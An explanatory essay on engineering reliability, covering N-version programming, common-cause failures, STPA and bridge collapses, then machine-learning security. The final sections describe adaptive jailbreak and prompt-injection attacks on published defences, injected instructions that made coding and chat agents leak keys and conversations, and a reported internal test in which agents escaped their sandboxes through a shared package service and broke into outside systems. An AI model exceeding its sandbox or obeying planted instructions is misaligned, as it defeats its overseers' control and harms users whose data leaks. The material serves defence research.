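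If the versions failed independently, the expected number of tests with two or more failures would be a million times (1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁), where *P*₀ is the probability that no version fails on a test and *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this number at 127. The actual number was 1,255, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

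Some students had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the program rounded its numbers. Shared teaching did not cause these mistakes, since students from both universities made each of them.

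### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programs had been written casually, by students, and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which they rarely found the same fault in two versions.

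Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that how well voting works depends on whether programs fail at the same time. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether failures are independent, and the critics had not tested that. A NASA group that included one of the critics later tested it, using 20 programs from four universities and a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group also found that the failures were not independent.

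Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, but their claim was narrower than people often suppose. They wrote that the result applied to one program and did not show N-version programming to be useless. In their data, a single version failed on about 700 tests in a million, while groups of three failed on about 40 on average, which is 17 times better. The rates in their table imply that if the versions had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about one test in a million.

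The best explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if one version fails on an input, the input is probably a difficult one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. This holds even if the programmers never influence each other. Let *θ* be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that two versions both fail is

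mean(*θ*²) = (mean *θ*)² + variance(*θ*).

If versions failed independently, the probability of two failing together would be the first term alone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. A single version fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1).

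AI models have made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

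Although voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share, Ron and colleagues conclude that it is still worthwhile, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

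### Three layers with a shared weakness

The same problem limits any protection built in layers, including defence in depth. Engineers often estimate it by assuming that a fraction *β* of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once. If each layer fails with probability *p*, the probability that all three fail is roughly

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]³.

The table uses layers that each fail once in 100 attacks or emergencies.

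| Share of failures with a common cause | All three layers fail | All four fail, if engineers add another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If just 1% of failures have a common cause, the three layers are about 100 times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests, and a fourth layer of the same kind adds almost no reliability. Engineers gain much more by finding and removing the shared cause, as they did with the backup generator in the cooling example.

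### How much testing can show

Engineers could try to avoid these assumptions by testing the finished system until they trust it, which works for modest goals. If a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λT*). For *λ* = 3/*T* this is *e*⁻³, or about 5%, so after *T* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*T*.

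A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To show this at 95% confidence, engineers would need to test for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years. The requirement is less strict than it sounds, since Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

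The formula also works with the number of uses in place of hours. The centre in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first serious accident there. That record could only show a risk below about 3 in 500 per patient. If AECL's 4 in a billion was a probability per treatment, confirming it would have taken 750 million treatments without an accident.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit with a different argument. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program, the formula behind Lindy's law applies to its failure-free hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, they should give the program an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. They would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving it an even chance of a billion more.

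Other evidence helps, but not enough. By the same kind of reasoning, a development method that has succeeded in its first ten projects has an 11/12 probability of succeeding in the next. Proofs are stronger evidence, but like the seL4 proof, they depend on a description of the system that may be wrong.

Butler and Finelli show that N-version programming does not overcome the limit either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, the system fails a thousand times as often, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers would therefore have to assume independence rather than prove it.

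Very reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of lost service a year. But people learned this by using many copies of the switches for a long time, while passengers on a new aircraft need the assurance before they fly.

### Accidents as failures of control

Since 2004, Leveson has developed a different kind of analysis, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure to control a dangerous process, whether or not any part has broken. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the method as having four steps, which a train's automatic doors can illustrate.

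1. **Name the losses and hazards.** Passengers could fall out or be trapped, so the hazards include doors that open on a moving train and doors that stay shut in a fire.
2. **Draw who controls what.** The door software sends commands to a motor. Sensors tell it the position of the doors and the speed of the train.
3. **Look for unsafe commands.** For each command, the analyst considers the four possibilities in the table below.
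4. **Ask how each could come about.** The answers become requirements for the design.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for "open the doors" |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The train has stopped and is on fire, but the doors stay shut |
| Given when dangerous | The doors open between stations |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The doors open just before the train stops |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The doors open only halfway |

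If the wheels lock on icy rails, a sensor that counts wheel turns reports a speed of zero while the train is still sliding, and the software opens the doors. Every part worked as specified, so an engineer who only lists broken parts could miss this accident. An analyst using STPA would ask why the software might treat a moving train as stopped, and then require a second way of measuring speed.

Comparisons with the older methods mostly favour STPA, but the evidence is thin. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students found more software safety requirements with STPA but took longer, and they found the three methods about equally easy to use. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for use in nuclear plants, reports that analysts using STPA have found faults in some systems that older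 methods missed. But Sulaman compared FMEA and STPA on the same collision-avoidance system for cars and found similar results.

These studies compare the problems analysts found on paper. They don't show whether STPA prevents more accidents, and a longer list of requirements may include some that matter little. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't replace a fault tree when engineers are choosing between a third pump and a generator.

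### Uses on AI systems

An analyst can apply STPA to a component without knowing how the component works inside, which makes the method attractive for AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published plan for keeping a potentially hostile AI model under control, and finds that STPA can reveal causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius also notes that the leading AI companies publish safety frameworks but do not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

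*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses STPA to work out what an AI agent must never do with its tools. It then proposes to enforce those limits by tracking where information comes from and where it may go, an approach related to the Bell-LaPadula rules. Adding a separate enforcement step is sensible because STPA can't make a language model follow the resulting rules.

Language models can also help with the analysis, which is slow and expensive. They may identify commands that could be unsafe and suggest how they could arise, but a tool that misses something can itself cause harm. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards it identifies include a report that goes out by email before anyone has resolved its errors, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis.

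### Where the old tools still work

Pumps, valves, sensors and processors still break at random, so failure rates and redundancy remain the right tools for them. Ariane 5 needed its second measuring unit in case the first one broke, but it was a mistake to expect the second unit to protect against an error in the software both units ran.

Fault trees also remain useful for systems that contain software, as long as analysts do not invent probabilities for programming mistakes. Even without probabilities, a tree can show that the failure of one program, power supply or sensor is enough to cause an accident. An accurate tree for the Therac-25 would have shown software errors leading directly to an overdose, because many of the old interlocks were gone.

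Statistical testing works when the required reliability is modest. Showing that an emergency system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which is often practical. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends such tests for its most demanding class of systems but also states that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

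Running different programs for the same task is most useful where a machine can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that turned red if two programs disagreed. The designers did not need to know which program was right, and the system failed dangerously only if both made the same mistake. An aircraft in flight can't stop, but the A310's flap controls could disconnect after a disagreement because the crew had other ways to fly and land safely.

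## Bridge design stretched past its tested range

Ariane 5's engineers reused software outside the setting it was written for, and bridge engineers have done much the same with methods of calculation. Bridges have no attackers looking for weak points, and their materials and shapes change slowly. Even so, some of the best engineers of their day followed accepted practice and built bridges that fell down.

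In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 accidents. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* describes the pattern they found in several famous bridge collapses. Engineers extend a successful design method to longer or lighter bridges until an effect that was once small enough to ignore causes a collapse. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", not a failure to provide the strength that the method required. Henry Petroski, a civil engineering professor at Duke University, developed the argument in several books and articles, including one in American Scientist (2004).

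| Collapse | Type of bridge | What the designers neglected or underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England, 1847 | Cast-iron beams with wrought-iron ties | Beams can twist and bend sideways under load, and the ties added to the strain |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | Iron trusses | The engineer allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that was possible |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | Steel cantilever | Parts under compression can buckle |
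| Tacoma Narrows, US, 1940 | Suspension bridge | Wind can set a flexible deck moving |
| Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia, 1970 | Steel box girders | Slight irregularities and stresses left by welding can make thin plates buckle |

Buckling, in which a part under compression suddenly bows sideways, is a simple example of how a minor effect can become the main cause of failure. The load that crushes a steel strut doesn't depend on the strut's length, but the load that buckles it falls with the square of the length. Suppose a strut 5 metres long would crush under 100 tonnes and buckle under 400, so its designer can safely ignore buckling. At 10 metres the two loads are equal, and at 15 metres the strut buckles under about 44 tonnes, less than half the load calculated from crushing alone.

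The five cases don't fit the pattern equally well. The Dee Bridge fits well, since its span of nearly 100 feet was the longest of its type. The official who approved it in 1846 disliked the design but virtually admitted that he had passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to work. The Tay Bridge fits less well. Petroski notes that none of its spans was longer than engineers were used to, and the head of the inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". According to Firth in *Learning from history*, box girders were still relatively new in 1970, so their designers had had little time to grow complacent.

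### Why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had a shallow deck

Clark Eldridge, an engineer for Washington State, first proposed a conventional suspension bridge at Tacoma, with trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck. He estimated the cost at $11 million. The federal agency helping to pay for it wanted something cheaper, and the state hired Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer who had advised on the Golden Gate Bridge. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) gives the final funding as $6.4 million.

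| Design | Main span | Depth of truss or girder | Span divided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldridge's proposal | 2,600 feet | 25 feet | 104 |
| Moisseiff's bridge, 1940 | 2,800 feet | 8 feet | 350 |
| Replacement, 1950 | 2,800 feet | 33 feet | 85 |

Moisseiff justified the shallow girders with deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan had devised. The older elastic theory calculated how much traffic would bend the deck as if the cables kept their shape. Melan took account of the cables' movement. If *M*ₑ is the bending moment (a measure of how strongly a load bends a beam) under the older theory, *H* is the horizontal pull in the cables and *v* is how far the deck sinks, the actual bending moment is roughly

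*M* = *M*ₑ − *Hv*.

On a long, heavy bridge *H* is enormous, so the cables do much of the work that engineers had assigned to the truss. The pull that comes from the bridge's own weight is

*H* = *wL*²/(8*s*),

where *w* is the weight per foot, *L* the span and *s* the sag of the cables. Eldridge's cables sagged 260 feet and Moisseiff's 232 feet over a longer span, which raised the pull by about 30% for the same weight per foot.

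The theory was correct about traffic loads, and the George Washington Bridge in New York had opened in 1931 with no stiffening truss at all. Engineers who reviewed Moisseiff's design in August 1938 cited it as a striking demonstration of the theory. They said they had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses but had full confidence in Moisseiff. The width of Moisseiff's bridge was only 1/72 of its span, a proportion without precedent, but they wrote that this "should give no concern". They treated wind as a steady sideways push, so the only limit they saw on narrowness was how much sideways movement drivers would tolerate.

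But the George Washington Bridge weighed 31,000 pounds per foot and the Tacoma bridge less than 6,000, by Brady's figures. The reviewers took comfort from a calculation that about six-sevenths of the stress in the cables came from the bridge's own weight. That share was high partly because a two-lane bridge carries little traffic. The wind, however, is just as strong on a light bridge as on a heavy one.

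### The collapse and the wind tunnel

The deck rippled in the wind even during construction, and after the bridge opened in July 1940 people drove across it for the thrill. Eldridge told a newspaper that the movement was harmless and that the design allowed for it "with a large factor of safety". The rough account below of the events of 7 November 1940 draws on Griggs (2022), the second part of the same history, and *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, from the state's transport department (WSDOT).

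1. In a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck rose and fell 38 times a minute.
2. Around 10 a.m. a band that connected the deck to the north cable slipped, and the deck began to twist instead, 12 times a minute and up to 45 degrees each way.
3. The twisting changed the flow of air around the deck, and the air pushed the deck further in the direction it was already turning. Engineers call this flutter.
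4. Shortly after 11 a.m. most of the main span fell into the water.

Flutter makes extra strength much less useful. If each twist is 2% larger than the last, the movement doubles in 35 twists, or about three minutes at 12 a minute. A stronger deck would last only a little longer. The deck needs to be stiffer, differently shaped or better at absorbing movement.

Engineers still disagree about the details of the collapse, but the official inquiries agreed that it involved forces designers had not usually considered. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind, but that the usual tests of stiffness against static forces do not necessarily apply to moving ones. Serway's *Physics for Scientists and Engineers* quotes a second board, which concluded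 that "forces heretofore not considered became dominant".

Wind destroyed several suspension bridges in the 19th century, and John Roebling studied such failures before he designed the Brooklyn Bridge with stiffening trusses and diagonal stays. These worked so well that by the 1900s collapse from wind-driven movement "seemed very remote", according to Sibly and Walker, quoted by Brady. Later designers thought the stays redundant and left them out. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a history of the older failures and wrote that engineers had forgotten them. Roebling's precautions had prevented the accidents that would have shown later engineers why the precautions were necessary.

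Wind-tunnel testing came slightly too late for the first bridge. When it fell, F. B. Farquharson of the University of Washington had been testing a 54-foot model and had recommended rounded edges for the girders, and the state had already ordered the steel. A national board of leading engineers then coordinated research from 1942 to 1954, according to Invention & Technology. The replacement bridge has open trusses and deck gratings that let the wind through. An engineer quoted in Construction Equipment Guide says that testing the cross-sections of cable-supported bridges for flutter in a wind tunnel is now common practice worldwide. Engineers kept deflection theory and added the aerodynamic checks it lacked.

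### Is there a thirty-year cycle?

The collapses in the table came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that this might be long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next, but offered the interval only as a point for discussion. Petroski took the interval more seriously, and in 1993 he named cable-stayed bridges, whose decks hang from straight cables attached to towers, as the type most likely to suffer the next major failure, around 2000.

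Four gaps are very little evidence, especially when somebody has picked the collapses from a much longer list. In 1850 a suspension bridge at Angers in France fell while soldiers marched across it in a storm, killing over 200 people. In 1889 wind brought down the Niagara-Clifton Bridge. In 1967 the Silver Bridge in the US collapsed and killed 46. US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse* quotes investigators who partly blamed forms of corrosion that engineers didn't know could affect such a bridge when it was designed. None of the three exactly matches Sibly and Walker's pattern, but neither does the Tay Bridge. With them included, the gaps are an irregular 3, 29, 10, 18, 33, 27 and 3 years.

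Most bridge failures have more ordinary causes, such as flooding. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* describes an American database that records almost twice as many failures in 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded, as in any other year.

No cable-stayed bridge suffered the predicted collapse. Petroski instead pointed to London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened in June 2000 and closed three days later because it swayed sideways. In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), he wrote that the closure "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure". After a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover, in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, that 2007 "might still be in the range". He later excluded Minneapolis because undersized steel plates, not a new type of behaviour, had caused that collapse.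 If a failure can come seven years early or late, the prediction is hard to get wrong, because the window covers about half of every thirty-year cycle.

The Millennium Bridge is doubtful evidence for another reason. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and when the bridge began to move, they fell into step to keep their balance, which made them push harder. Petroski argues that footbridges had become long and slender enough for this force to matter. But Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* reports that the movement had nothing to do with the bridge's particular form and that many other bridges would sway under similar crowds. Petroski himself mentions two that did, the Auckland Harbour Bridge in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987. If swaying counts as failure, those two belong in his series, and neither fits its timing.

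The London Millennium Bridge is better evidence that engineers lose track of what their profession knows. One of its engineers told Building's *Not with a bang but a wobble* that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Newland (2003) writes in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge* that the effect was already on record but not well known. Fujino and colleagues had published a paper on it in 1993, which is listed in the references for *Lateral Vibration on a Pedestrian Cable-Stayed Bridge* (2018). Engineers fixed the bridge by adding dampers, which absorb movement, and it reopened in February 2002.

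### Safety factors

Some of the profession's habits have lasted from cast iron to concrete. The best known is the safety factor, the load that would break a structure divided by the largest load its designers expect. A beam that breaks at 60 tonnes and is expected to carry at most 10 has a safety factor of 6. The royal commission that followed the Dee collapse recommended a factor of 6 for cast-iron railway bridges. Cast iron can have hidden flaws and snaps without warning. Wrought iron and steel usually stretch before they break, so engineers accepted lower factors for them.

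Many modern codes split the single safety factor into smaller ones, some for loads and some for materials. European rules normally divide the specified strength of concrete by 1.5 and that of steel reinforcing bars by only 1.15, because concrete varies more from batch to batch. Concrete rated at 30 megapascals therefore counts as 20, and a bar rated at 500 counts as about 435. These codes use limit state design, which separately checks each way a structure could become unfit for use. Blockley's *The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* connects this method to the longer history of structural safety. Engineers still keep a margin between strength and load, but they have reset the numbers for each material as they learned how much its strength varies.

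A safety margin covers only what is in the calculation. Designing for three times the steady wind load does not protect a bridge from flutter if the designer has left flutter out, which is why Eldridge's large factor of safety did not help. In a book reviewed in *Failed Bridges* (Happy Pontist, 2010), Scheer surveyed bridge failures and found hardly any that more detailed calculation could have prevented. In many of them, the engineers had never considered the danger.

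### Load tests and inquiries

A load test can reveal a danger that nobody has calculated, because engineers load the bridge and see what happens. It works on any material, but the test load has to resemble the real one. The Solferino footbridge in Paris opened in 1999 after a test in which 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to expose unwanted movement. The bridge passed, but it swayed under the opening-day crowd and closed the same day.

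Public inquiries have changed even less. Officials investigated the Dee, Tay, Quebec and Tacoma collapses in much the same way, and their reports often changed how engineers worked. Truss bridges built after the Tay inquiry could resist much stronger winds. After the box-girder collapses, which killed 39 people, Britain introduced formal technical approval of designs and independent checking for complex ones. Hazel McDonald, Scotland's chief bridge engineer, writes in the foreword to Fish's *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt* (2025) that engineers now take both for granted in new construction. Such rules would have made it harder to accept the 1938 review at Tacoma, which did not include a check of the stresses.

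Fish counts well over 1,200 deaths in bridge collapses worldwide since 2000, a small number given that there are tens of millions of bridges. But he finds that rigorous public reports on collapses are the exception, and that some countries and transport operators publish nothing.

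## Old security ideas applied to machine learning systems

Defences against attackers are harder to test than bridges, because attackers study a defence and adapt to it. Machine learning researchers learned this in image recognition, but many neglected it when they turned to language models.

### How defences against adversarial images fell

Around 2013 researchers found that a change too small for people to notice could fool an image classifier, a neural network that names what a picture shows. They called the altered picture an adversarial example. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photo of a tabby cat that a classifier labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After an invisible change to the photo, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence.

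The attack uses the same mathematics as training. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its error on a picture. The attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture to increase the error, in small steps:

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = limit(*x*ᵢ + *αg*ᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢ is the picture after *i* steps, *g*ᵢ is the direction of change that raises the error fastest (the gradient), and *α* is the size of a step. The "limit" function pulls back any pixel value that has moved too far from the original. Tiny changes add up because a picture contains many numbers. If changing each of 150,000 numbers shifts the classifier's score by 0.0001 towards a wrong answer, the score moves by 15 in total.

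Many researchers proposed defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences worked even against an attacker who knew everything about the network. Seven relied, deliberately or not, on making the gradient useless, so that standard attacks had no direction to follow. Some cleaned up each picture before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. But a cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, so an attacker can calculate the direction as if the cleaning step did nothing. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

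The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples. The better one still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, and its designers' claims held up.

After this, researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020, but it didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 of the recent defences they tested. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that had broken another defence instead of working out what would break their own. Tramèr and colleagues used only known tools, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they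 reported every defence they chose.

Carlini's talk includes an even simpler case, a defence published at a top security conference. When its designers ran their attack, the classifier became more accurate, which should have worried them. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. According to Carlini, researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress.

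### The same method against language models

Language models face two common kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids, such as give dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text to make the model work against its user. By 2025 researchers had published many defences against both, and most had tested theirs on fixed lists of old attacks.

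Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 of these defences with methods tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table lists four of the prompt injection defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
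|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text so that the model can tell which parts to trust | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 96% |
| PIGuard | A second model screens the text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice, once without the user's request, and looks for actions that appear both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

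On the standard fixed attacks, Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% and Meta SecAlign 2%.

None of the image defences from 2018 appears among the 12, and the attack algorithms had changed too. Gradient-based attacks work very well on images but unreliably on text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Nasr and colleagues relied more on automated search, models trained to write attacks, and a competition with over 500 people. In a subset of cases where they compared the two, the people together always found a successful attack, while automated search did so 69% of the time. The practice of studying a defence and building an attack around it carried over from images. Carlini worked on all three studies, so at least one researcher brought that practice from images to text.

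*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that adaptive attacks can be automated, at least in part, although Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that nobody could do this. It describes a program in which a language model reviews which attempts succeeded, guesses the type of defence and writes a new attempt. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on one small model, but 28% of the program's attacks got through. The attack by Nasr and colleagues had a much higher success rate, the 71% in the table, but it also used the detector's confidence scores, which AutoDojo's attacker does not receive.

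Fixed tests also go out of date as models improve. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a selection of older test attacks never worked on a recent model, even with no defence installed, while 17.5% of the newly written attacks succeeded.

### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. The agent receives the request and the emails as one stream of text, so it may obey the instruction in the email.

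Engineers have seen this confusion before. In the classic buffer overflow, a program runs an attacker's input as if it were code. Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language of database commands. A website might build a command by pasting in the name a customer typed, so any command words in it became part of the command. *StruQ* (2024) points to the database designers' solution, the prepared statement. The program sends the command and the name separately, and the database never treats the name as a command.

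StruQ tried to separate instructions from data in language models by supplying them as two inputs and training the model to follow only the instructions. Nasr and colleagues broke this defense in every case they tried. Databases enforce the separation in ordinary code, and non-executable memory enforces it in hardware, but StruQ relied on the model having learned it.

Agents also sometimes need to follow instructions they find while working, such as those in the manual for a new tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this to programs that load extra code while they run, as web pages do. A browser tracks which site each script came from and restricts what the script can reach, but an agent usually can't tell who wrote a sentence and has no equally dependable way to restrict the sentence's influence.

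### Treating the model as untrusted

If nobody can make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, engineers can still limit the damage when it obeys them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that engineers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, keeping the model outside the trusted computing base and using a reference monitor to check each action before it happens.

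To support this, the paper matches eleven real attacks on AI products to the security principles that the products violated.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow: private data must not reach places that aren't cleared for it | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance: attackers must not be able to alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
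| Allowance for human mistakes | 2 |

In one case, a hidden instruction in a code file led the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and leak them over the network. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had overlooked one. In another case, a planted document changed the memories that ChatGPT's Mac app kept about its user, and the app then sent every later conversation to the attacker. The paper's text also counts the second case as a failure of least privilege, which would raise the total for that principle to seven.

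The researchers chose the attacks and classified them afterwards, so the tally can't measure how often each principle fails in practice. It also doesn't show that anyone could have enforced the principles while keeping the products useful.

Another case in the paper had no outside attacker. OpenAI was running agents in internal tests with some of the model's safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes without internet access, but they shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The shared service acted as a covert channel, much like those Lampson described in 1973.

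Some critics conclude from such incidents that no sandbox will hold a capable model. The paper argues in reply that these sandboxes broke the principles, because the agents could send unchecked requests through the service, and it gave them far more access than they needed. That is a fair answer, but the standard is demanding because companies run many large shared services, and the paper accepts that checking all the indirect routes through them is difficult.

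### Where the principles fit badly

To apply least privilege, someone must know what a program is for. An Android developer writes an app for a fixed set of tasks, and a reviewer can read the code to see which permissions it needs. An agent has no such code, because it decides what to do after it gets a request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and comment on it, but do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. It could clear its memory and start again, which is safe but loses useful information. If it keeps its memory, text from the web page may influence the choice of new permissions.

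People also state their rules in ordinary language. "Don't share sensitive data" is clear enough to a colleague, but a reference monitor needs a definition of which files are sensitive and who counts as an outsider. Developers can use a language model to translate the rule or to judge each action, but the trusted computing base then contains a component that sometimes makes mistakes. If a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who learns what causes the errors can do better.

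It can also be unclear where to put the check. Many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and it is hard to tell from a click what the agent is doing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to a website, where a purchase or a deletion is easier to recognise.

Permissions that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives an example in which one agent writes the evidence that a second agent uses to decide whether to release a restricted resource. The first agent can use the resource once it is released, so it can influence a decision about its own access. Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule has the same weakness if one keyholder can persuade the other.

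Parisel proposes measuring how far an agent's reach extends across an organisation. The distance between two resources is

*d* = *F* × 2^(−(2*D* + 1)),

where *D* is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. With *F* = 1.75, two resources in the same finance office at depth 3 are about 0.014 apart. A finance resource and an engineering resource that share only a division at depth 1 are about 0.22 apart. The organisation sets a threshold, identifies every pair of agents whose influence on each other reaches it, and requires explicit approval for each pair. It also limits the span of resources that any agent can reach, directly or through others, and forbids arrangements like the one in the example.

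"Least autonomy" adds to least privilege instead of replacing it. Parisel has tested it only on an invented company. It also counts every possible chain of influence, including ones agents wouldn't use, so a real company might get a very long list of warnings. Still, the point about combinations of permissions is sound, and a review that looks at one permission at a time would miss them.

### CaMeL

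In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design that separates instructions from data and enforces that separation outside the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague.

1. A planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to the colleague.
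2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It can't use any tools.
4. The software keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the summary, it checks the developer's rules, such as whether this colleague may read the notes.

If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but the program has no step that emails a stranger. This resembles control-flow integrity in ordinary programs and has a similar gap. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that an attacker can still control what the quarantined model writes, so the colleague may receive a false summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes the general design mathematically and finds that planted text can't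 add an action but can make an answer wrong. It also describes a leak in which planted text makes an answer depend on private data. If the program does one thing when the answer is 1 and another when it is 0, anyone who sees which action followed learns something about that data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems of several agents with five different models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without it and 0.2% with it. They had switched off the data rules in step 4, so the drop came from fixing the plan in advance.

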